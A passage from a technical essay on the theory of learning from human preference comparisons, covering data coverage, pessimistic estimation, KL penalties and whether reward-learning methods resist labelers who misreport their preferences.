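which is the ordinary estimate minus the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on its error. Zhu and colleagues split the loss of the policy that maximizes Ĵ into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

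The middle part is at most zero because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. The last is at most zero whenever the ellipsoid contains the true parameter, because Ĵ is then an underestimate. That leaves the first part, which is at most 2f · κ_i(π*). With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is therefore at most

C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) · κ_i(π*),

and uniform coverage no longer appears. The same proof works with any other policy in place of π*, so the pessimistic choice does nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well.

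Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the two methods give different results. The example has one context and four options, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Option | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1, all against a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 against a₁, one against a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one, against a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

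The best option is a₄, which the labeler never saw. The designer can learn the second weight from the many comparisons of a₁ with a₂, and needs only that weight to value a₄. But only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ gives information about the first weight. The labeler prefers a₃ but picks a₂ 27% of the time. When that happens and n is large, the MLE of the first weight is almost certainly positive. Option a₁ then looks better than a₄ and a₂ looks better than a₃, so the designer picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is. For large n it is about 0.27.

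The pessimistic designer avoids this mistake. The coefficients of a₁ and a₂ are about √n and the radius shrinks only like 1/√n, so their penalties do not shrink toward zero as n grows. The coefficient of a₄ is close to 1, so its penalty shrinks toward zero. Option a₃ has no features and therefore no penalty, so it is a safe choice worth exactly 0. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, this designer loses at most 0.1, and the loss goes to zero as n grows.

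In this example, the estimate of θ never becomes perfect, even as the total number of comparisons n goes to infinity. A large n is not enough if some direction receives only a fixed number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues link this failure to over-optimization, in which a policy's true reward first rises and then falls as developers train it harder on a learned reward. Earlier experiments had found this pattern.

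They also prove that no method can improve much on pessimism in the worst case. For more than six features and enough data, they construct problems in which the best policy's coefficient is at most Λ and every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on one of them. In each context, either of two options could be best, and the labeler has seen one of them in only a 2/Λ² share of the comparisons. This lower bound matches the upper bound in d, n and Λ, so doubling the coefficient can quadruple the number of comparisons needed. The construction doesn't show whether the factor 1/γ is necessary, because all its weight vectors have length at most 1.

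### Features that both options always share

The coefficient defined above can be infinite even when the comparisons contain all the information needed to choose between the options. Zhu and colleagues consider a single context with two options, a₀ with features (1, 1) and a₁ with features (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so Σ_i has a 1 for the second feature and zeros elsewhere. With λI added, the coefficient of a₀ is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which grows without limit as λ shrinks. But the choice between a₀ and a₁ depends only on the second weight, which the comparisons measure directly.

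They fix this by subtracting a fixed reference vector v from all features. For any given θ, this lowers every policy's value by ⟨θ, v⟩, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With v = (1, 0), option a₀ has features (0, 1) and its coefficient is 1/√(1 + λ), which is at most 1. The coefficient now measures how well the data cover the difference between a policy and the reference.

The choice of v can change the pessimistic ranking, even though it doesn't change the ranking for a given θ, because the penalty becomes f times the length of z(π) − v. A policy with features v has no penalty, and every other policy is penalized for the uncertainty about its advantage over v. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. In their four-option example, that is a₂, which appears in every comparison. Measured against a₂, option a₄ has features (−1, 1, 0) and a coefficient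 of about √n. A single comparison cannot rule out that the first weight is positive, so a₃ and a₄ both look worse than a₂ in the worst case, and the pessimistic designer picks a₁ or a₂ whatever the labeler answered. The loss is then always at least 1, which is worse than with the plain MLE. The data must cover the difference between the reference and the best policy, and choosing a common option as the reference doesn't guarantee this.

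Kleine Buening and colleagues don't use a reference vector and assume that every Σ_i is invertible. This assumption rules out any feature that all of a labeler's pairs share, even a harmless one. A reference vector would fix this in their setting too, because the level of each labeler's rewards doesn't matter for average welfare.

If every option has its own weight, a labeler need not compare two options directly, because differences add up along a chain of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues note that Σ_i then describes a graph with a link between any two options that the labeler compared. The coefficient for the difference between two options is finite if a chain of links connects them and infinite otherwise. If the comparisons are spread evenly over a chain of m links, the coefficient between its ends is m, so a chain of three links takes nine times as many comparisons as asking about the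 two ends directly.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

The usual RLHF objective penalizes a policy π for moving away from the original model, called the reference policy π_ref. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) over the actions that π takes. The designer maximizes J(π) − KL/η, so a large η means a weak penalty. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s) · e^(ηr(s, a)). Zhu and colleagues argued that such a penalty gives developers some of the benefit of pessimism because it keeps the policy near the data, and more recent work makes this argument precise.

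If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalized policy never makes an action more than e^η times as likely as π_ref does, whatever the true reward is. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every policy worth considering, up to that factor. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* to prove that a designer with Bradley–Terry comparisons can use the plain MLE without pessimism, and that the number of comparisons needed for a loss of ε grows like 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε². That number also includes a factor of ηe^(2η), so weakening the penalty from η = 1 to η = 5 multiplies it by about 15,000.

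Pessimism removes this exponential factor. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by the largest ratio of a policy's probability for an action to that of π_ref, which generated the data. It also uses a measure that, for linear rewards, averages the squared coverage coefficient over the policy's actions. With a pessimistic estimate, the number of samples needed grows like η/ε times the coverage of the best penalized policy alone. The paper's lower bound shows that this multiplicative dependence on single-policy coverage is unavoidable.

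Pessimism helps here for a different reason. Under a KL penalty, the loss is at most η times the mean squared reward error under some policy between the best one and the learned one. With a plain estimate, the designer can't control which policy that is. If a pessimistic estimate is too low everywhere, the squared error is largest under the best policy, so it is enough for the data to cover that policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) also uses pessimism, and extends the 1/ε rate under single-policy coverage to the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two arguments.

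Zhao and colleagues need no coverage condition for some other penalties, such as the χ²-divergence. It penalizes a policy much more severely than KL does for taking actions that π_ref rarely takes, so the best policy and the learned one both stay close to the reference. In their simulations, reference policies with poor coverage led to a lasting disadvantage under KL, but almost none under χ² once the sample was large.

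Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, show how the loss changes as the KL penalty weakens. Their setting has S contexts and A actions without shared features, and the learner sees noisy rewards directly. Let C be the coverage of the best penalized policy, and let a larger η mean a weaker penalty. The loss is of the order ηSAC/n while η is below √(n/(SAC)), and √(SAC/n) above it. With SAC = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the threshold is η = 10. A strong penalty with η = 1 gives a loss of about 0.01, while any penalty weaker than η = 10 gives about 0.1, the same as with no penalty. Both rates depend on coverage, and the paper's lower bounds match them up to logarithmic factors.

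All of these guarantees compare the learned policy with the best penalized policy, not with the highest-reward policy. The best penalized policy can fall short of the highest reward by up to log(C′)/η, where C′ is the largest probability ratio between the highest-reward policy and π_ref. To reduce that shortfall to ε, the designer must increase η in proportion to 1/ε, and then η/ε again scales as 1/ε². The penalty therefore reduces the need for coverage mainly because the penalized target is easier to reach. That target may suit a developer who trusts the original model, but a designer who wants to maximize the labelers' welfare still has to gather the missing comparisons.

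The penalty helps in a similar way in multi-step tasks. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) presents a method that learns from reference data without a separate coverage assumption. On some problems, however, the reference policy's coverage multiplies the required sample size by a factor polynomial in 1/ε.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

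The designer can also improve coverage by asking the labeler to compare new pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of answers, the labeler compares them, and the designer refits the policy. If the batches are large enough, each new policy is closer to the target, so its answers differ in more relevant ways and the next batch is more informative.

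Kim and colleagues measure coverage by the smallest C for which, in every direction, the target policy's feature covariance is at most C times that of the policy generating the pairs. Each covariance is taken around that policy's own average in each context, so features shared by all answers drop out without a reference vector. A method that only has pairs from the initial policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. They put the total for their repeated scheme at C · log(1/ε).

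The logarithmic dependence cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors, because each Bradley–Terry answer carries a limited amount of information about the weights, whichever pair the designer shows. Estimating a weight to within ε therefore always takes on the order of 1/ε² answers. Fresh data can remove the factor of C once the policy is near its target, but not the ordinary noise in the answers.

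Kim and colleagues also propose a scheme that needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons it needs doesn't depend on the initial policy's coverage. It adds pairs from an optimal design, a distribution over pairs that the designer computes before training so that no direction is badly covered. In their experiments on language models, repeated DPO did better than training on a fixed dataset. With many labelers, though, either scheme would require each labeler to take part in at least two rounds.

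Training on fresh answers does not always improve coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by how many answers a model must generate, on average, to produce a best one. In the paper's example, the original model needs at most six. The model is then trained with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind most reinforcement learning of language models. The expected reward rises throughout, but in the first phase the best answer becomes exponentially rare, and training stalls for a very long time. A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to get near the highest reward. Repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy avoids this problem, because each stage can then use a strong penalty.

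The learner in this example knows the true rewards, so the problem comes from the optimization, not the estimates. It still matters for collecting comparisons, because a designer who drew new pairs from such a policy would almost never show a labeler the best answer, even while the measured reward was improving.

### What full coverage requires

When a proof assumes full policy coverage and unlimited data, it needs the value difference between any two policies to become exact for every labeler. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, it is enough that

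√((z(π) − z(π′))ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (z(π) − z(π′))) / √n → 0 as n grows,

for the worst pair of policies π and π′ and the worst labeler i. This holds if uniform coverage stays bounded. It also holds if coverage gets worse as data come in, provided that it does so more slowly than √n. In terms of the data, n times the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_i must grow without limit, counting only directions in which policies differ. In the four-option example this product is stuck at 1.

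The condition applies to each labeler separately. Suppose one labeler compares only pairs that differ in detail, and another compares only pairs that differ in caution. Together their data have the ideal 50/50 split, and a pooled fit would have a coefficient of 2 for the policy (1, 1). With separate rewards, both labelers' coefficients for that policy are infinite, because the model does not connect one labeler's weights to the other's.

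Full coverage also requires more comparisons with each added feature. If each comparison varies one of d features by 1, and all features get equal shares, the policy with every feature at 1 has a coefficient of d. The rough calculation from the start of this section then gives d³/ε² comparisons per labeler, which is 100,000 for ten features and an error of 0.1. Varying all ten features at once, in balanced combinations of more and less, reduces the coefficient to √d and the number of comparisons to 10,000. The actual reduction is smaller if the labeler has strong preferences, because their answers to pairs that differ in many ways are often predictable.

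## Results proved as if the rewards were known

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume perfect estimates to prove three negative results. Two existing methods reward labelers for lying, one lying labeler can ruin the policy for everybody else, and any method that never rewards lying must sometimes do very badly. One can test each result by putting the estimation error back in.

### What counts as a profitable lie

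In their model, a truthful labeler draws each answer at random from the Bradley–Terry formula with their true parameter θ_i. A lying labeler picks a false parameter θ̃_i and draws every answer from the same formula with θ̃_i instead. A method is strategyproof if, for every labeler i, every false θ̃_i and every possible set of answers from the others,

E[J_i(π̂) when i answers according to θ_i] ≥ E[J_i(π̂) when i answers according to θ̃_i].

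Here π̂ is the policy that the method returns, J_i is always computed with the true parameter, and the average is over the randomness in labeler i's own answers. A method is ε-strategyproof if the right side can exceed the left by at most ε. Since ε is in units of reward, a tolerance of 1 is large, because a reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do not let a labeler flip an answer after drawing it, because that would make manipulation hard to distinguish from correcting noise. This restriction strengthens their negative results, since the lies they find that benefit a labeler belong to a narrow class. It also weakens any positive guarantee, because a real labeler can give any pattern of answers, including patterns that fit no parameter.

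The definition does not entirely exclude noise correction. Suppose a single labeler's reward is 0.25 higher for option a than for option b, and a designer sees 20 comparisons of the two and picks the one with more wins. If the labeler answers truthfully, the designer picks b about 29% of the time by chance. If the labeler instead answers as though the difference were 2.5, this almost never happens, and their expected reward rises by about 0.07. There are no other labelers, and the designer wants what the labeler wants, so exaggeration helps here only because the data are finite. With perfect estimates, multiplying the parameter by ten would not change the choice, and the labeler would have no incentive to exaggerate.

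### A lie that reverses the welfare comparison

The first criticism is of Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method by Zhong and colleagues that learns the labelers' rewards jointly. The example has two labelers with true parameters (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two options with the same features in every context.

| | Features | Labeler 1, true | Labeler 2, true | Labeler 1, false report (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
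| Option a | (½, ½) | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Option b | (¾, 0) | ¾ | 0 | ¾ |

If both labelers report truthfully, a has a total reward of 1 and b has ¾, so the designer picks a and labeler 1 receives ½. After the false report, the totals are ½ for a and ¾ for b, so the designer picks b and labeler 1 receives ¾.

On this pair, labeler 1 only exaggerates a real preference. They prefer b by 0.25 but pretend to prefer it by 0.75, so they pick b 68% of the time instead of 56%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies this as an extra way to manipulate that comes from noisy answers, because labelers can change how often they choose an option as well as which option they favor.

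The proof assumes perfect estimates, but much less accurate ones would be enough. The designer's decision depends on the sum of one reward difference per labeler, which favors a by 0.25 before the lie and b by 0.25 after it. If the designer fits each labeler separately and both labelers compare a with b n times, the variance of the estimated sum is between 8.3/n and 8.8/n. With about 550 comparisons each, the margin of 0.25 is about two standard errors, so the designer chooses a after the truth and b after the lie about 98% of the time.

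With less data, labeler 1 gains less from exaggerating, but still gains. At 20 comparisons per labeler, exaggerating raises the chance of b from about 35% to 65%, which is worth 0.07 to labeler 1 instead of the full 0.25. Picking b more often can never make this designer less likely to choose b, so exaggerating never hurts labeler 1, however noisy the estimates are. Proposition 3.3 therefore holds for a plain welfare maximizer at any realistic sample size. Assuming perfect estimates simplifies the proof by making the gain a round number and by avoiding an analysis of how Zhong and colleagues' method estimates rewards from shared data, where one labeler's answers can also affect the estimates for the others.

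Taken literally, the assumption is impossible in this example. If a and b are the only options, every comparison has the feature difference (−¼, ½) or its opposite, so adding any multiple of (2, 1) to a labeler's parameter changes none of their answers. It only shifts that labeler's rewards for a and b by the same amount, which matters for the second method but not for average welfare.

### Lying to the max–min rule

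MaxMin-RLHF, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues, maximizes the expected reward of the worst-off labeler. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the two options and labeler 1, and give labeler 2 the parameter (½, ½). Option a is worth ½ to both labelers, while b is worth ¾ to labeler 1 and ⅜ to labeler 2. If both report truthfully, the designer picks a, which has a minimum reward of ½. If labeler 1 instead reports (1, −1), the minimum appears to be 0 for a and ⅜ for b, so the proof concludes that the designer picks b and labeler 1 receives ¾.

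This conclusion overlooks randomized policies, which the paper's own definition of a policy allows. Suppose the policy picks b with probability w. According to the reports, labeler 1 gets ¾w and labeler 2 gets ½ − w/8. The first rises with w and the second falls, so the minimum is highest where they meet, at w = 4/7. Labeler 1's true reward is then

½ · 3/7 + ¾ · 4/7 = 9/14 ≈ 0.64.

The labeler still gains by lying, but the gain is 0.14 instead of 0.25. If both labelers are truthful, mixing does not help and the designer still picks a.

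Labeler 1 can recover the full gain with a smaller lie, by reporting (½, −½). Option a then appears to be worth 0 to them and b appears to be worth ⅜. Labeler 1 appears worse off than the other labeler at every w below 1, and the two appear equally well off at w = 1, so the designer always picks b. Because the max–min rule favors whoever appears worst off, the best lie understates how good the desired option is, whereas under the welfare rule the best lie overstates it.

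Perfect estimation is a stronger assumption here because the max–min rule depends on the level of each labeler's rewards, which cannot be determined from comparisons of a with b. Adding a third option with features (0, 0), and therefore zero reward for every labeler, solves this. Comparing a and b with this option shows how far their rewards are above zero. The rest of the example is unchanged because no max–min policy would use the third option.

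The truthful outcome is also a borderline case, because both labelers get exactly ½ from option a. If the designer underestimates both of labeler 1's rewards by 0.1, labeler 1 looks worse off, and even the truthful policy gives b a probability of 27%. Overestimating them by 0.1 leaves the truthful policy at a and lowers the probability of b under the modest lie from 100% to 80%. The lie is still clearly profitable in both cases, so the second half of Proposition 3.3 also holds under moderate errors, provided that the data contain comparisons that fix the reward levels.

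### How much damage one labeler can do

A lie that benefits a labeler need not be harmful, since a method that isn't strategyproof might still choose nearly the best policy. Proposition 3.4 is meant to rule out this possibility for Pessimistic Social Welfare. As before, B bounds the norm of the parameters and L bounds the norm of the feature vectors. The proof uses three features, and no labeler cares about the third.

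- Labeler 1 has the parameter (0, 1, 0).
- Each of the other k − 1 labelers has (B/(k − 1), 0, 0).
- Option a has features (√(L² − 2ε²), 0, 0).
- Option b has features (0, ε, √(L² − ε²)).

The other labelers get all their reward from a and none from b, while labeler 1 gets none from a and a tiny ε from b. Labeler 1 now reports (0, 0, B), a strong preference for the irrelevant third feature. The reported total for b becomes B√(L² − ε²), just above the total of B√(L² − 2ε²) for a. The designer therefore picks b, and total welfare falls from nearly BL to ε.

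This is correct with infinite data and full coverage. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that estimation error would have no effect, because ε does not depend on the reward parameters. But ε determines the margin by which the lie succeeds, roughly Bε²/(2L). With B = L = 1 and ε = 0.1, option b wins by only 0.005. With two labelers and a separate MLE for each, each labeler must provide about 1.6 million comparisons for that margin to equal two standard errors. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises this number to about 16 billion.

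The attack still works when the data are weaker. With 100 comparisons each and ε = 0.1, the two options look about equally good to the designer, who picks b about half the time. If labeler 1 had been truthful, the designer would almost never have picked b. The lie therefore destroys nearly half of the welfare on average, though it cannot cause the near-certain and near-total loss in the proposition.

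The example can also be made more robust. Option a does not need features of almost the maximum length. Shrinking its first feature lowers the welfare at stake but leaves a wider margin for the lie to work. The table shows this tradeoff for two labelers with B = L = 1.

| Labeler 1's true gain, ε | Value of a to labeler 2 | Margin of the lie | Comparisons needed from each | Welfare lost if the lie succeeds |
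|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.005 | 1.6 million | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.745 | 0.25 | 620 | 87% |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 16 billion | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 620 | 99% |

Near-exact reward estimates are necessary only for a loss close to the absolute maximum BL. A loss of 99% of the available welfare takes a few hundred comparisons, however small ε is.

The proof also overstates the loss, because it adds up the labelers' rewards, while the paper defines social welfare as their average. Dividing both options' welfare by k reduces the loss from about 0.89 to about 0.09 with ten labelers and ε = 0.1. If false reports are also limited to length B, no other example can give the larger figure. A false report changes one parameter by at most 2B, and two policies' features differ by at most 2L, so the false report can reduce total reward by at most 4BL and average reward by at most 4BL/k.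 With 100 labelers and B = L = 1, the average loss is at most 0.04.

The March 2025 version of the paper calls the resulting policy "almost arbitrarily bad", and the abstract of the NeurIPS version describes "arbitrarily large misalignment". Both descriptions are right about the ratio of achieved to possible welfare, because dividing both quantities by k leaves the ratio unchanged. They are also right about average welfare if reported parameters can be any length, since one labeler could then report a parameter k times as long as anybody else's and outweigh the rest. Finite data make this easier, because a labeler who always picks b has an infinite MLE. But if the designer caps the estimates at B, as the theory usually does, the 4BL/k bound on the average applies again.

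The example also shows that ε-strategyproofness does not rule out large welfare losses. Labeler 1 gains only ε by lying, so the method passes a test with tolerance 0.01 in this example, but it can still lose 99% of the welfare. A guarantee about incentives must therefore be paired with a separate welfare guarantee that holds for the lies labelers might still tell.

### From reward parameters to ballots

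Existing methods can be manipulated, and methods that prevent this can also perform badly. Theorem 3.5 shows that every strategyproof method has a worst-case expected loss of at least (k − 1)/k, where the best policy has a welfare of about 1. Corollary 3.6 restates this as a ratio, showing that a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The abstract of the NeurIPS version includes the words "in the worst case", which the first version's abstract leaves out. The qualification is needed because a method that always obeys labeler 1 is strategyproof, and it is perfect whenever everyone agrees with labeler 1.

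The proof uses the reward-learning method to build a voting rule for k voters who each rank m alternatives. It treats the voters as labelers and the alternatives as options in a single context. Each option has its own feature, so a labeler's parameter is just a list of the options' rewards. A labeler's favorite is worth 1, the second choice 1 − δ, and the option in place j > 2 is worth δ(m − j), with δ close to zero. Each labeler therefore values the top two options almost equally and the rest very little. The voting rule runs the reward-learning method on these parameters and declares its choice the winner. If no labeler can gain by reporting a false parameter, no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking.

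By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any deterministic, strategyproof voting rule for such an election is a dictatorship if at least three alternatives can win, meaning that one fixed voter's favorite always wins. Majority voting between two alternatives is strategyproof without being a dictatorship, since voting against one's favorite can only hurt it. With three, a voter whose favorite has no chance often does better by backing their second choice. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, uses the theorem to explain why no perfect rule exists for three or more alternatives.

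Suppose a strategyproof method had a loss below (k − 1)/k everywhere. It could not be a dictatorship. If labeler 1 were the dictator and liked a₁ best and a₂ second, while all the others liked a₂ best and a₁ least, the dictator's choice a₁ would have an average reward of 1/k, and a₂ would have almost 1. The method also could not restrict itself to two winners. When all labelers have the same ranking, it must choose one of their top two options, since every other option has a reward near zero. With four or more options, no set of two winners includes one of the top two for every possible ranking. (The proof states this condition as k ≥ 4, but the number of options is what must be at least four.) The method would then be strategyproof, have no dictator, and allow more than two winners, which is impossible by the theorem.

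This argument depends on perfect estimates because it treats the winner as a function of the labelers' parameters. With finite data it isn't one, since the same parameters can produce different answers, and different answers can produce different policies. Even a deterministic method therefore turns each list of reported parameters into a lottery over options, so the relevant theorem is the one about voting rules that may use chance.

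### When the outcome is a lottery

If the designer picks one labeler at random and follows that labeler's preferences, no labeler has a reason to lie. With ten labelers, nine of whom like a₂ best, this random dictatorship achieves an average welfare of 0.91, compared with 0.1 when the one labeler who disagrees is always the dictator.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore construct a second example to cover lotteries. Each labeler i has a private favorite a_i that is nearly worthless to everyone else, and all share the same second choice b. Random dictatorship always picks somebody's private favorite and achieves 1/k, while b would give everyone almost 1. They then use a 1978 theorem by Gibbard, according to which, in their summary, a strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and "duples", rules under which only two fixed options can ever win. With K candidates for the role of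 b, the duples pick at least one of them with probability at most 2/K. If that candidate is the shared second choice, the mixture does hardly better than 1/k.

But some strategyproof lotteries are not mixtures of this kind. Suppose the designer draws a labeler at random and then tosses a coin between that labeler's top two options. No false ranking can produce a better pair than the true top two, so a labeler never gains by lying. In the case just described, this rule picks b half the time. With ten labelers, its average welfare is about 0.55 and its loss 0.45, half of what the theorem requires. This is consistent with Gibbard's result, because its one-voter components may use the voter's whole ranking, not only the top place.

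For rules based on rankings, the bound can still be proved with a different example, in which each labeler has r private favorites instead of one, all worth nearly 1, and ranks the shared option in place r + 1. A strategyproof one-voter rule can't give a lower place a better chance than a higher one, on average over all ways of naming the options, because the voter would then gain by swapping the two. So the shared option wins with probability at most 1/(r + 1), which is 1% when r = 99, and the welfare falls toward 1/k as r grows.

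The second difficulty is that the proof establishes a weaker form of strategyproofness than the theorem requires. A ranking is enough to tell whether a voter gains when the outcome is certain, but when the outcome is a lottery, the answer depends on how strongly the voter prefers one option to another. Gibbard's theorem for lotteries over ranked ballots therefore requires truthful voting to be best under every assignment of utilities that agrees with the voter's ranking. The proof assigns only one list of rewards to each ranking, so it establishes strategyproofness only for that list.

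This matters because a nearly perfect rule exists for those particular rewards. Suppose there are ten labelers, twenty options and δ = 0.000001. With probability 99.9%, the rule chooses the option that appears most often among the labelers' top two. Otherwise, it picks a random labeler and tosses a coin between their top two. A labeler could hide their second choice to help their favorite win under the first part, but would gain at most δ. Promoting a third-ranked option would gain them at most 17δ. Either lie replaces one of their top two options in the coin toss, which lowers their expected reward by about 0.00005, roughly three times the largest possible gain. Labelers therefore do best by reporting truthfully, and the rule loses only about 0.001 of the achievable welfare, not 0.9.

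The rule does not refute Theorem 3.5. A strategyproof reward-learning method has to withstand lies from every labeler whose parameter is in the allowed ball, and this rule would fail with labelers who value their second choice only half as much as their first. The setting allows the full range of utilities, but the proof doesn't use it. A proof that did would have to apply a theorem about lotteries to the method itself, which may respond to the strength of preferences, rather than to an election that counts only rankings.

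### Exact strategyproofness with finite data

If each labeler makes a finite number of comparisons, a more direct argument avoids both difficulties. Fix everybody else's answers, and let Z(θ) be the expected features of the chosen policy when labeler i answers according to θ. A labeler with true parameter θ then expects ⟨θ, Z(θ)⟩ from telling the truth. Compare this labeler with a milder one, whose parameter is tθ for some t between 0 and 1. If neither gains by imitating the other, then

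⟨θ, Z(θ)⟩ ≥ ⟨θ, Z(tθ)⟩ and ⟨tθ, Z(tθ)⟩ ≥ ⟨tθ, Z(θ)⟩,

and dividing the second inequality by t shows that the two sides of the first are equal. Now let t shrink to zero. The milder labeler's answers approach coin tosses. There are only finitely many possible records of answers, and their probabilities change smoothly with θ, so Z(tθ) approaches Z(0). Hence

⟨θ, Z(θ)⟩ = ⟨θ, Z(0)⟩.

Every labeler does exactly as well by tossing a coin for each answer as by telling the truth, so no report θ̃ can change the expected features. If one did, a labeler whose parameter points in the direction of the change Z(θ̃) − Z(0) would do better by reporting θ̃ than by tossing a coin.

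A method that satisfies the definition exactly must therefore ignore its labelers, or at least behave on average as if it did. Suppose there are m options with one feature each, and all labelers want the option that the method picks least often. Their average reward is at most 1/m, even though they agree completely. Since m can be larger than k, the bound of (k − 1)/k holds for finite data and can be proved without a voting theorem.

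In Theorem 3.5, however, the failure arises because the labelers want different things and the designer cannot find a good compromise without giving them a reason to lie. With finite data, exact strategyproofness already rules out obeying a single labeler, because that labeler would exaggerate to be sure of being understood, as in the example with 20 comparisons. Perfect estimates remove this motive. The policy can then depend on the direction of θ however short θ is, and jump when θ passes through zero. Obeying a single labeler becomes strategyproof again, and the conflict between labelers is the only remaining obstacle.

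With real data, the exact definition is therefore too strict to separate good methods from bad ones, and it is more useful to prove results about the version with a tolerance ε. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also calls strict strategyproofness typically too restrictive. It treats a group's utility as the probability that the policy gives to the group's top choice, and its method limits how much a group can gain in equilibrium, when all groups misreport strategically. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the stronger requirement that reporting truthfully be nearly optimal whatever the others do. They meet it by replacing the average of the labelers' parameters with a median and restricting the available policies.

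## The median rule with known and with estimated rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues call their method the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It takes the median of the labelers' weights on each feature, whereas a welfare maximizer takes the mean. If three labelers have weights of −5, 0.2 and 5 on caution, the mean is about 0.07 and the median is 0.2. If the third labeler claims 50 instead of 5, the mean rises to about 15 but the median stays at 0.2.

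### The algorithm

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the MLE θ̂_i for every labeler, together with its confidence ellipsoid C_i.
2. Choose one parameter from each ellipsoid and take the median of the k chosen weights, separately for each feature. Repeat this for every possible choice and collect the resulting vectors in a set M.
3. Judge each policy π by its worst value over M, which is the minimum of ⟨μ, z(π)⟩ for μ in M. As before, z(π) stands for the policy's expected features.
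4. Return the policy with the highest worst value.

With a single feature, every ellipsoid is an interval, and M runs from the median of the lower ends to the median of the upper ends. Suppose the policies can reach any value z of the feature from −1 to 1. If M is entirely positive, the designer picks z = 1, and if it is entirely negative, z = −1. If M has zero in its interior, every z except 0 has a negative worst value, so the designer picks the neutral policy z = 0. Which policy is neutral depends on where the feature's zero is. If the feature runs from 0 to 1, the designer in the same case picks a policy with none of the feature.

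The median should always be one of the reported weights, as it is when k is odd. When k is even, many textbooks average the two middle values. With two labelers, this is the mean, which gives labelers a reason to exaggerate. Taking the lower middle value avoids this. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't specify a convention, but their proof treats the median as one of the reported weights.

### Known rewards and a box of policies

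The method also assumes that the vectors z(π) of all available policies form a hyperrectangle, a d-dimensional box with sides parallel to the feature axes. In the simplest case, the box is [−1, 1]^d, so a policy exists for every combination of feature values between −1 and 1.

If the designer knows every θ_i, each ellipsoid shrinks to a point and M contains only the vector μ of medians. The designer then maximizes

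μ₁z₁ + μ₂z₂ + … + μ_dz_d.

In a box, each z_j can be chosen independently, so the designer sets z_j = 1 where μ_j is positive and z_j = −1 where it is negative. With an odd number of labelers and no zero weights, μ_j is positive exactly when most labelers have a positive weight on feature j. The algorithm therefore amounts to d separate majority votes, one for each feature, on whether to have more or less of it.

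No labeler can gain by lying in such a vote. A labeler who likes feature j already has what they want if the median weight is positive. If the median is negative, it is another labeler's weight, and it stays negative whatever this labeler reports. Combining lies about several features doesn't help either, because a labeler's reward is a sum over features and each feature has its own vote. This argument is the first step in the proof of Theorem 4.1, and it gives exact strategyproofness.

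The idea goes back to a result Hervé Moulin published in 1980 on "single-peaked" preferences. Suppose a group must choose a point on a line, and each member has an ideal point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. Choosing the median of the reported ideal points is then strategyproof, because a member whose ideal is above the median can shift it only by reporting a point below it, which moves the outcome further from their ideal. In the box, each labeler's ideal value of a feature is one of the two ends, so Moulin's result applies to each feature separately.

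The impossibility theorem from the previous section does not apply here because it assumes that labelers might rank the outcomes in any order. A box with two features has four corners, which can be ranked in 24 ways. Linear rewards produce only eight of these rankings, leaving ties aside, since anyone who ranks (1, 1) first must rank (−1, −1) last. This excludes the earlier example of how badly dictatorship can do, in which labeler 1 ranked a₁ first and a₂ second, while everyone else ranked a₂ first and a₁ last. In a box, the others' ranking would make a₁ and a₂ opposite corners, so labeler 1 would have to rank a₂ last.

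Exact strategyproofness also depends on leaving out the KL penalty. With the penalty, the policy responds to the size of the median μ as well as its sign. Suppose the reference policy chooses z = −1 or z = 1 with equal probability, and η = 1. The best penalized policy then has an average z of tanh(μ). In the example with weights −5, 0.2 and 5, if the middle labeler reports honestly, the average z is about 0.20, which is worth 0.04 to that labeler. If the same labeler claims a weight of 5, the average rises to about 1, which is worth 0.20. Moulin's result would apply again if labelers cared about staying near the reference policy as much as the designer does, since each would then have an ideal point inside the interval.

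### When the policies do not form a box

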